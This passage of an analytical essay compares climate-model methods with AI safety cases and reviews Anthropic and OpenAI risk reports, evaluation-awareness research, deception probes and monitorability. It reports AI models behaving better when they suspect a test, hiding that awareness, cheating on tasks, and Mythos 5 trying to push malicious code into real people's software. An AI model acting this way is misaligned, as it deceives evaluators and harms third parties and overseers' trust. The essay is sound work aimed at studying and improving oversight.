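The conclusion rested on moderate confidence in two general claims, that Opus 4 had no consistent dangerous goals and that it could not reliably carry out complex sabotage without getting caught. The rest of the argument depended on the details of each pathway. Most of the six months' work went into finding out who would notice if the model did something strange, whom they would tell and how fast anyone would respond, which took conversations with hundreds of people.

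Evidence about internals had a supporting role. Bowman lists interpretability as one possible input to the argument about intentions, and says the exercise showed that a method Anthropic had not prioritised could have made part of the case much stronger. A problem with file permissions that nobody had been tracking was crucial to two or three of the pathways. An ordinary security setting can matter more to a safety argument than a discovery about the network, because it limits what the model can do regardless of the model's intentions.

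A group inside Anthropic and another at METR reviewed the work. Anthropic (2025) gave both groups the passages it had removed from the public version, and METR could request information from many parts of the company. Both groups agreed with the overall risk assessment but doubted some of the arguments and evidence. The review also led Anthropic to change its practices, including how it trained models, so that their written reasoning would better reflect what they were doing.

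### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic's reports in early 2026 continued to emphasise behaviour. The main claims of the *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 were that experience with earlier models and knowledge of the training gave little reason to expect dangerous goals, that tests before release had found none, and that the model could not undermine those tests. Anthropic's company-wide *Risk Report* from February 2026 began with the first two of these claims.

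It became harder to claim that a model can't undermine its tests as models got better at recognising when they were being tested. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* on Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) added evidence from monitoring training, and examined abilities a model would need to deceive its testers, such as keeping secrets and reasoning in ways that people can't read. According to a passage quoted in the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, the risk was still very low, but higher than for previous models.

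Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* describes how Anthropic's researchers used interpretability to look for signs in the model's activations that it had recognised a test without mentioning it. When they suppressed those patterns to see whether its behaviour changed, the model became more deceptive, and the increase was larger than in other recent models.

That result made the behavioural tests less reassuring, because some of the model's good behaviour may have depended on its suspicion of being tested. The tests alone could not have revealed this, which is a reason to trust interpretability more as a check on them. But suppressing a pattern may damage something else in the model, so the altered model is only a rough guide to how the original behaves when it doesn't suspect a test.

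In June, Anthropic (2026) still rated the alignment risk from its next model, Mythos 5, as "very low". (The summary had at first said "low", and the company corrected it.) The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) set out a more elaborate argument with eight claims. The third claim is that severe misalignment is very unlikely to be present throughout a model's behaviour without anyone having noticed it. Anthropic supports it with four sub-claims:

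| Source of evidence | How likely Anthropic considers unnoticed, pervasive misalignment |
|---|---|
| Experience with earlier Anthropic models | Unlikely |
| Experience with training processes designed adversarially | Somewhat unlikely |
| The training of the models in question | Somewhat unlikely |
| The alignment assessment of those models | Unlikely |

The errors in these four sources may not be independent. Anthropic's experience with earlier models is reassuring partly because earlier assessments found nothing terrible. If the assessment methods consistently miss some kinds of problem, the evidence in both the first and last rows of the table is weaker than it looks.

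Anthropic considers its safeguards "likely" to prevent catastrophe from misalignment that it knows about or that appears only in certain contexts, but only "somewhat likely" to do so if the misalignment is unknown and pervasive. The argument therefore depends heavily on the claim that such misalignment is absent, which an incomplete account of a network's internals can't establish. Findings about internals can support the alignment assessment, but that assessment is only one of four sources of evidence. Anthropic also lists as a limitation the possibility that models recognise tests more often than it believes.

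METR's outside review was also more limited than in 2025. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. A review of this kind can find gaps in an argument but can't independently check the facts. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted METR's review but did neither.

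On September 1, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 put the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment at "low", up from "very low". Anthropic had already discussed the change in the August report, and attributed it to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. The company had been studying models' internals for years, but it changed its conclusion because of what models had done.

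The rating stayed at "low" for Mythos 5.2 in November. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agreed, but complained that Anthropic's judgements on such thresholds come down to "vibes". The company collects a lot of data and then decides, without having said beforehand which results would change its decision.

Anthropic's assessment of Mythos 5.2 used internal evidence on a larger scale. An investigator with interpretability tools examined each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scored whether the model had privately treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice. 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more out of 10, compared with 32 to 36% for three other recent models. But cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gave little or no estimate of how this awareness changed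 the model's behaviour, or even in which direction.

The objection matters because auditors can't use the 43% figure to correct a test result without that estimate. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of situations that it takes to be real and never when it detects a test. If it detects 43% of the tests, the audit will find misbehaviour in 1.1% of transcripts, about half the true rate. If it behaves the same either way, the audit will be accurate even though the model detects 43% of the tests. Measuring the difference in behaviour would require an intervention like the one on Mythos Preview and a check that suppressing unrelated patterns has no similar effect.

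### OpenAI's safety cases

OpenAI has started to apply safety cases to training as well as release. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), it argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because new abilities emerge at each level of capability, which makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. Its first guidelines covered technical safeguards, operational practices and investigations of misalignment incidents.

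OpenAI's approach in November relied mainly on containment and observation. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* sets out four kinds of protection: tests of alignment, sandboxes (closed computing environments), safeguards that block harmful actions, and monitoring. The company keeps models in sandboxes during research and closely monitors their behaviour once its own staff start using them. Knowledge of the models' internals could improve the alignment tests, but the other three protections can work without it.

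Relying on a sandbox and monitors is a sensible way to build a safety case while the models are poorly understood. The case then depends on understanding the sandbox and monitors, which people designed, rather than the model. They still have to be understood well, because a capable model may find a fault in the sandbox that its designers missed.

### Does the person who decides understand the case?

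The person who approves a model may not understand the evidence in its safety case, even when that evidence is good. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) propose a method for checking whether the approver understands it. They argue that writing a good safety case used to show that its writers understood the system. That is less true when developers work in a hurry and an AI can produce a coherent document that nobody has thought through.

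According to Barrett and colleagues, a decision-maker needs to understand four objects:

- the *safety justification*, meaning the claims, argument and evidence that the system is safe enough;
- the *system in context*, which includes the model's permissions, its monitors and the people around it;
- the *decision in its frame*, meaning what the decision is for and what happens if it is wrong;
- the *selection of the frame*, meaning why this is the right decision to be making rather than some alternative.

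Someone could fully understand the justification, the system and the decision and still answer the wrong question. For example, a company might carefully decide whether to give an AI agent full access to its code without considering whether the agent could do the job by only suggesting changes. The method therefore makes everything else conditional on how the question is framed.

The first of the method's two main documents, the *Understanding Basis*, explains why the available understanding is enough for the decision. It builds on Assurance 2.0, a method for writing safety cases that Bloomfield developed with John Rushby, and on the philosopher Catherine Elgin's account of understanding. For Elgin, understanding is roughly a commitment to a connected body of information that is grounded in fact, responds to evidence and lets a person draw new conclusions.

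*Tethering* means grounding the argument in fact. Each line of argument has to end in evidence, with an explanation of where that evidence came from, why it is trustworthy and how strongly it supports the claim. An accurate test score can still tether a claim poorly. For example, if evaluators test a model's stealth on a few simple tasks, the results are only weak evidence that it lacks the stealth to deceive a real company.

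Elgin calls simplifications *felicitous falsehoods* when they are not literally true but are true enough for the purpose, and help people understand by leaving out distracting detail. One example is the one-box climate model that Cox and colleagues used, which may be true enough for year-to-year temperature swings but not for the slow warming of the deep ocean.

Barrett and colleagues distinguish felicitous falsehoods from useful assumptions, which people adopt to proceed with the analysis and which may turn out to be true. Anyone who relies on a felicitous falsehood already knows it is false and has to show that the error doesn't matter for the decision. Many statements about a network's internals could be felicitous falsehoods. For example, "this feature represents deception" leaves out the feature's weaker activations and everything else in the network that contributes to deception. The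 statement may be true enough for deciding which conversations a person should read, but not for deciding that nobody needs to read any.

The Understanding Basis also has to be coherent. The parts of the argument must fit together, and the team must explain any departure from what experts in related fields do. Barrett and colleagues also warn about *pathological* coherence, which a team can achieve by leaving out awkward facts or defining the system so narrowly that it excludes the problem.

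### What the decision-maker does not grasp

The main claim of the second document, the *Personal Understanding Statement*, is that the decision-maker understands enough to make this decision. For each part of the case, the decision-maker says whether they can defend it themselves or are relying on someone else's understanding. If they are relying on someone else's, they must still know what role the part plays and give reasons for their trust.

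They then show how well they understand each of the four objects by reasoning through it, explaining it, predicting how it would change under new conditions, challenging it, and saying how to revise it. The proposed tests include retelling part of the formal argument as a story, defending the case without help from an AI, and responding to a plausible AI-written argument that contains a logical flaw. The last test seems especially useful because it would catch people who accept any argument that reads well.

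The statement also contains a register of what the decision-maker doesn't understand. Each entry records how well they understand the item and, separately, whether the decision depends on that understanding. The entries below are invented examples for a company that wants an AI agent to write software for its robots.

| Item | Grasp | Does the decision depend on it? | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
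| How the network produces code | None | No, if other controls catch harmful code whatever its cause | Record the gap and continue |
| How the robot's hardware limits its force | Its role only | Yes | Rely on the engineers, and state why they are trustworthy |
| Whether the tools that check code all miss the same faults | Partial | Yes | Find out, or do not approve |

Barrett and colleagues call a harmless gap in understanding "felicitous ignorance". The first entry shows how a company could reasonably use a network whose internals nobody there understands. But that gap is harmless only if the controls work, so the third entry matters more.

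The register would be a useful addition to existing risk reports. Anthropic already lists the possibility that its models recognise tests more often than it thinks. With a register, the person who approves the model would also have to say whether they would still approve it if that were true.

Decision-makers also record any unease about the case, even if they can't explain it, and then search for problems that were left out or understated in the argument. If they are still uneasy after the search, they treat the unease as a formal objection.

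### Two trials

A team of four tried the method over 12 weeks, with support from a research leader and the method's developer. They played the experts and decision-makers at RobotCorp, a fictional company whose robots work alongside people. RobotCorp's chief executive wanted to use a coding agent based on Google's Gemini 2.5, and the team had to consider the risk of scheming, in which the agent secretly pursues its own aims.

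The analysis for RobotCorp started with a real safety case, in which Google DeepMind had argued that the model lacked the stealth and situational awareness needed to cause severe harm by scheming. That case didn't transfer well to RobotCorp. It covered use inside Google and assumed Google's oversight, which RobotCorp would not get with the model. Reviewers took "severe harm" to mean more than $1 billion, while RobotCorp's limit was $10 million. Serious objections had also gone unanswered.

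The team tested four candidate felicitous falsehoods in Google's case, including the claims that human stealth is a fair substitute for AI stealth and that a model without stealth and situational awareness can't cause unacceptable harm. None qualified. The team raised three as objections to the argument because the evidence for them was too weak, and had already replaced the fourth, which equated the oversight of humans with the oversight of AI. This is a good result for the method, since it showed that several steps that might have passed for reasonable simplifications were unsupported.

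The team then redesigned the case. They aimed for less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of unacceptable harm over three months, and divided this allowance among possible causes:

- 1 in 20,000 for harm involving human malice;
- 1 in 40,000 for the agent's mistakes;
- 1 in 40,000 for its scheming.

These add up to 1 in 10,000, but nobody had derived the overall target or assessed how confident to be in it. The new case relied mainly on two protections against sabotage of the robots' software: physical limits that no software could override and stricter checks of the agent's code. The team kept Google's argument as a third line of support but expected to drop it. None of the three requires evidence about the network's internals.

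In the RobotCorp case, material that the agent writes, such as its descriptions of code changes, counts as evidence only if someone confirms it independently. Anthropic's August report includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. By RobotCorp's standard, such a review could alert people to a problem, but Claude's approval would not count as evidence of safety.

Most of the evidence for the new controls did not exist, so the team also changed the decision, from whether to deploy the agent to whether to fund more work on the controls. Barrett and colleagues regard this as the main success of the trial, because trying to understand the case had improved both the system and the decision. That is fair, but it also means the method has not yet supported a decision to deploy anything.

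Comparing the RobotCorp case with guidance on human insiders revealed further gaps. The case did not cover the risk that the agent might manipulate employees. It also left out the risk that the agent might help an outsider get into the company's systems, because it assigned misuse to a separate safety case.

In the second trial, the team sketched how the method would apply to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, which argues that superintelligent AI would wipe out humanity. No such system exists to measure, so the argument has to rest on theory and indirect evidence. The method still helped the team find the less well-supported parts of the argument. The team also suggested that if people can't understand a highly advanced AI, knowing this would itself be useful to those making decisions about it.

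The team designed tests for all four objects and all five abilities in the RobotCorp trial, but nobody took them. Writing the statements led team members to admit gaps in their understanding, even though they had worked on the case themselves. No one knows whether the tests can distinguish a decision-maker who understands a case from one who has only read it. The trial also did not settle how a chief executive could justify trusting a technical chief who trusts a research head who trusts the safety engineers. One way to start would be to plant errors in a copy of a real risk report, give it to the people who approve models, and see whether those who do well on the tests find more of the errors.

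## Where the comparison between climate models and AI fails

A developer who borrows climate scientists' methods assumes that language models resemble climate models in the ways those methods depend on. The two kinds of model differ in at least eight ways. Most of the objections these differences raise have a reasonable reply, and one difference favours AI, but a few weaken evidence that a safety case would need.

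### Parts that people wrote and parts that training produced

Climate modellers can trust some parts of a model because they come from well-tested physics. There is good reason to expect the equations for moving air, for example, to hold in a warmer world. O'Loughlin and colleagues note that when climate models agree on a result, scientists sometimes take this as a sign that the models' shared equations and inputs produced it. Language models also agree on many things, but they share mostly training text and training methods, and no theory explains why these should produce good behaviour in unfamiliar conditions.

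Many parameterisations are empirical too, and modellers tune their settings. Clouds cause much of the disagreement about future warming, and they are among the processes whose simulation relies least on basic physics. Climate scientists therefore have long experience of relying on model components that no theory guarantees.

That answers only half of the objection, because even a purely statistical rain formula has a known purpose and place in the code, whereas researchers have to find the parts of a neural network before they can test them. They often succeed. For example, Barez and colleagues describe how people inspecting language networks in 2015 and 2016 found neurons that tracked quotation marks, brackets and line length, although nobody had designed them to. But a search can miss parts, and Barez and colleagues warn that the gap between what models can do and what people understand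 of them may widen as models grow.

### The model and the thing it represents

A climate model represents the Earth. If the model is wrong, people may build a sea wall too low, but the model doesn't cause the flood. An AI agent can cause harm directly. The counterpart of a climate model is therefore the researchers' explanation of the AI system, and the system itself corresponds to the Earth.

| In climate science | Counterpart in AI |
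|---|---|
| The Earth | The AI system in use |
| A climate model | An explanation of the system, such as a circuit diagram |
| Observations | Measured activations and behaviour |
| A parameterisation | A rough summary of activity that the explanation leaves out |
| Tuning | Adjusting an explanation until it fits the chosen examples |
| An ensemble of models | Several independent explanations of the same network |

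All the models in CMIP try to represent one planet, so the spread among them gives some indication of how uncertain scientists are about it. Language models from different companies are separate systems, so the differences among them don't measure anyone's uncertainty about any single one. To measure that, several teams would have to explain the same network independently. Paulo and Belrose did something like this on a small scale when they retrained autoencoders on one language model and got different features.

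An explanation of a neural network can also match the network's predictions for the wrong reasons, just as a climate model can match observations. O'Loughlin and colleagues cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argued that many methods for explaining a network compute summary statistics of its predictions. Such a summary can be plausible without accurately describing how the network made those predictions.

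The distinction weakens the comparison less than it seems to, because climate scientists also study their models as objects. When Zhu's group investigated the cap on ice crystals in CESM2, they were studying a piece of software and used the Earth only as the standard for what it should have done. A developer who traces bad behaviour to a circuit is doing the same kind of work, so the lessons about diagnosis carry over directly. The lessons about comparing models with observations also apply, as long as the explanation of the AI system is what gets compared with observations.

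### A system that researchers can rerun

Climate scientists have only one Earth with one history, so they cannot rerun the twentieth century without aerosols to see how much aerosols cooled the planet. They also had to wait until 2012 to properly check the British forecast of global temperature from 1999.

AI researchers are much better off than climate scientists in that they can experiment on the system they want to understand. With a network's weights, they can repeat a run as often as necessary. Lindsey and colleagues, for example, replaced Texas features with California features in the network they were studying. Climate scientists can replace clouds only in a model, so what they learn applies to the Earth only if the model is right about everything else that matters.

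But few people have the weights of the leading commercial models, and researchers can rerun only the network, not its surroundings. When an agent sends emails or edits a live website, nobody can reset the world to how it was before. Developers therefore test the agent in a simulation, which is a model of the real world and can be wrong about it, as any such model can.

### A system that reacts to tests

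Some language models behave differently when they detect a test, whereas the atmosphere behaves the same way whether or not a satellite is observing it. Language models can often distinguish tests from real use, an ability known as evaluation awareness.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell 413 transcripts of tests from 333 transcripts of real use. The transcripts included conversations and coding sessions. The score is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of three leading companies did better than its predecessors. The choice of transcripts could change the ranking, because about 11% of the variation in the models' ratings of real transcripts depended on which AI model had taken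 part in the original conversation.

A model that can recognise a test when asked may not consider whether it is being tested unprompted, or may do so without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, reports tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed this awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. A developer who counted only written disclosures would have concluded that evaluation awareness was falling.

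UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published in December, contains the institute's latest findings. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its thoughts. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of US models within a few months.

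A model can suspect it is in a test and dismiss the idea, or believe it and behave as before, so the 96% figure doesn't mean that Mythos 5.2 changed its behaviour in 96% of runs. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one study in which saying they were in a test had little effect on what reasoning models did, and another in which recognising a test and acting on that recognition varied independently.

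When awareness does change behaviour, it can make a model look better or worse:

- *Better.* peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave models a task that tempted them to cheat. Adding a line that said the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The same line had barely affected Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the result very tentative, and it comes from a single task.
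- *Worse.* In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test at the UK institute, Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into software maintained by real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, without valid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. A mistaken belief about the test is therefore not a full explanation.

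Awareness of being tested can make a model look better or worse than it is, so a developer can't correct for it with a single safety margin. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the UK institute disagree about whether newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 because of improved training or because they were aware of the test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment because the model mentioned being in a test so often that the evaluator considered its own results unreliable.

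The best reply is an OpenAI study, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), which compared six models in tests and in real use on long tasks where an agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six handled these situations worse in the tests than in real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed its success rate substantially, with correct and incorrect descriptions moving the rate in opposite directions. The models may have done badly in the tests mainly because they misjudged what the testers wanted.

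This suggests that developers can measure the gap between tests and real use, and OpenAI has begun to track it. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) combines fixed tests with monitoring during training and use, and with adversarial audits, because each method has weaknesses. Comparing tests with real use works for decisions that agents make often. It can't cover an act that has never happened in real use, because there is nothing to compare the test with. Such acts matter most in safety cases for powerful models.

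Researchers can also intervene on the network. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports that every model it examined represented tests and real use differently in at least some layers. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes work by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its activations so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. Because they had created the difference, they knew when they had removed it. Nobody could be as sure with a model whose behaviour in real use is unknown.

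### Training that changes what a signal means

Tuning a climate model to match a satellite record doesn't change the Earth's clouds, so other observations can still expose the model's errors. Training an AI system, however, changes the system being assessed. Suppose a developer uses a detector to look for signs of deception in a network's activations, then trains the network to keep the detector's reading low. The reading would fall if the network became more honest, but also if it began to represent dishonesty in a way the detector misses.

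Detectors can stop working even if nobody trains against them. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reviews linear probes for deception, which have scored between 0.96 and 0.999 on kinds of deception absent from their training data, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. It also cites a study of four models given further training on problems with checkable answers. The training never used the probes, but afterwards their average score on unfamiliar material was 0.376, which is worse than guessing, although the results varied widely.

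*The Truth Was Never Gone* questions what such failures show. Suppose researchers fit a probe only on cases where the model is instructed to answer truthfully. The true answer is then always the instructed answer too, so the probe may have learned to detect either. If the model is later instructed to deceive, the two answers differ, and a probe that detects the instructed answer will seem to fail at detecting truth, even though the network may still represent it.

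Whichever account is right, a detector that worked before a round of training may not work after it. Keeping a signal out of training is a sensible precaution, but the developer also has to validate the detector again on the new version of the model, using cases where the true answer and the expected answer differ.

### No conservation law for conduct

Physics limits how wrong a climate model can be without anyone noticing. Doubling carbon dioxide adds about 4 watts per square metre. Over a year, that is about 126 million joules per square metre, enough to warm the top 100 metres of the ocean by 0.3 °C if none of the heat escapes. If doubling carbon dioxide warmed a simulated ocean by 3 °C within a year, scientists would know the energy budget was wrong without needing a second model or a measurement.

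No known law constrains AI behaviour the way physical laws constrain the climate. A network that has answered a million requests politely could answer the next one maliciously without breaking any known law. Deception detectors face a similar problem, because nothing guarantees that a network has an internal feature that must activate whenever it deceives someone. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) explains that deception would be easiest to detect from a network's internals if such a feature existed.

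The same work comes closer to a law when it argues that current models have to write out long reasoning to carry out a fairly complicated plan, which would give a monitor something to read. But this describes models in 2025. A year later, UK AISI found that GPT-6 Astra could solve maths problems without writing out any steps, including problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. 凤凰网科技 reports that earlier models had managed only problems that would take about six minutes. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) concludes that many of the properties that monitoring depends on are weakening, some faster than expected.

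AI has no equivalent of the conservation laws used in climate models, but this weakens the comparison only somewhat, because those laws leave much unsettled even in climate science. CMIP6 models obey them at least approximately and still disagree widely about climate sensitivity, and neural networks with the laws built in still made large errors in a warmer climate. AI developers can also put hard limits on what a system can access. The lack of such laws is still a real loss, mostly because they provide an easy way to spot absurd results.

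### Likely ranges and rare failures

Climate assessments mostly estimate a probable range for a quantity, such as the 66% or 90% range for climate sensitivity. A safety case for a widely used AI system may have to show that a failure happens less than once in a million uses, and evidence that is good enough to estimate a probable range can be nearly useless for showing that.

A bell curve and a Student's *t*-distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails, can have the same centre and exactly the same 90% range. They would be hard to tell apart using observations from the middle of that range. But a value with a one-in-a-million chance of being exceeded under the bell curve has about a 1-in-300 chance under the *t*-distribution, so the choice of curve changes the risk of such an extreme about 3,000-fold.

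Sherwood and colleagues faced a mild form of this problem. When they used other plausible assumptions, their estimate of the chance that climate sensitivity exceeds 4.5 °C more than doubled, even though that outcome isn't very rare.

Climate scientists study unlikely outcomes, and for that purpose some would keep the models that run too hot. They use those models to describe what a bad outcome would be like, which helps people prepare but doesn't show that the outcome is rare. AI developers have an advantage in showing rarity because they can run millions of tests and apply the 3/n rule. But *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) warns that confidence in such a safety case depends on how well the tests cover real conditions, and that no amount of past evidence guarantees future behaviour.

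### Precaution and permission

Uncertainty about the climate can be a reason to act. Suppose a disaster would cost 100 times as much as preventing it, so prevention is worth paying for if the chance of disaster is above 1%. Suppose also that experts can say only that the chance is between 0 and 20%, with every value equally likely. Prevention is then worthwhile because the experts can't rule out the high values, which bring the average chance to 10%.

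If the same numbers describe an AI system that might cause a disaster, and the disaster would do 100 times as much harm as releasing the system would do good, the experts' ignorance becomes a reason to withhold it. To justify release, the developer needs knowledge that brings the average chance of disaster below 1%. So a climate model may be good enough to support cutting emissions even if people understand it poorly, but an equally poor understanding of an AI system can't support a claim that it is safe.

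Philosophers discuss such questions as problems of inductive risk, the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it has to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. In his example, we should demand more evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

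Richard Jeffrey argued in 1956 that scientists can report probabilities and leave decisions to others, instead of accepting hypotheses themselves. The IPCC works roughly this way when it publishes a range with a level of confidence and lets governments choose their policies. A safety case, however, has to conclude that a system is acceptably safe, so whoever writes it must also decide how much risk is acceptable.

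Value judgements can also enter a study well before its conclusion. Heather Douglas (2000) described studies of rats exposed to dioxin in which pathologists examined the same slides of liver tissue and counted different numbers of tumours. Deciding whether a borderline slide shows a tumour implicitly involves weighing the harm of a false alarm against the harm of a miss. People who grade an AI model's answers constantly make such decisions, and they often work for the company that wants to release the model.

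A safety argument can easily shift the burden of proof without anyone noticing. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* includes an example argument that a new language model is safe because it matches or beats ChatGPT and Gemini on safety benchmarks. This rests on the assumptions that the older systems are safe enough, that the benchmarks measure what matters, and that the new model has no dangerous ability the others lack. A critic would have to show that one of these assumptions is false, when the developer should have to show that they are true.

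The asymmetry depends on the decision being made, whether the subject is climate or AI. Some people propose to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere, and they would need climate models to show that this wouldn't ruin the rains that a billion people depend on. They would be asking for permission to act, and models that easily justify cutting emissions may be far from adequate for that. Withholding a useful AI system also deprives people of its benefits, and the decision should take this into account. Climate science's success in supporting emissions cuts is therefore a poor precedent for AI developers, and its difficulties with dams and small valleys are more relevant.

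### Shared and slow, private and fast

Outside researchers can analyse the results of CMIP's shared experiments, as Schlund and colleagues did to test emergent constraints that others had proposed. The process is slow, and it took four decades to narrow Charney's range for climate sensitivity appreciably.

The companies that sell leading AI models hold most of the evidence about them, and that evidence goes out of date quickly. peralice reported that models often keep cheating even when they are obviously being tested. Four days later, a new model's behavior contradicted this finding. Outsiders who want to know how much test awareness affects Mythos 5.2 have to wait for Anthropic to publish an estimate, which cheema has requested.

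Companies have begun to give outside assessors access. In November 2026 a research organisation agreed to spend six weeks inside OpenAI reviewing the company's own alignment tests, and to report to the public as well as to the company (Transluce, *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). OpenAI signed agreements with four such assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but says the arrangement falls short of the employee-like access Sam Altman had promised in September.

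O'Loughlin suggests that climate scientists who use AI could design intercomparison projects specifically to diagnose components. AI companies could do something similar without sharing their weights if each ran the same agreed interventions on its own models, such as suppressing signs of test awareness, and published the change in behaviour. People could choose to remove this difference, unlike the missing conservation law.

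### Which differences do the most damage

A difference between climate models and AI weakens the comparison more if it affects many kinds of evidence and if further work is unlikely to remove it. The differences below are ranked roughly by these two criteria.

| Rank | Difference | Reason for its place |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI systems react to tests, and training changes what internal signals mean | It can corrupt behavioural tests, audits and detectors at the same time |
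| 2 | A safety case has to support permission | The same gap in knowledge counts against the claim instead of for it |
| 3 | Failures may be rare | Evidence about typical behaviour says little about the tail |
| 4 | No known law limits conduct | Absurd results are harder to spot, though hard limits on access help |
| 5 | Development is private and fast | Serious at present, but companies and governments could change it |
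| 6 | Training produces the parts | Finding them takes work, and the list may be incomplete |
| 7 | The AI system is the target, not a model of it | Mostly a matter of pairing the right things |
| 8 | Researchers can rerun and alter a network | This favours AI |

The top two places are close. Someone who thinks that developers will soon learn to measure the effect of test awareness reliably would put the need for permission first, since no experiment can remove it. The order also depends on the use. Whether the language model behaves differently in tests hardly matters for the office whose clerk reads every letter before it goes out, but it matters a great deal for an agent that works unsupervised, because the tests before release may be the only chance to catch a serious fault.
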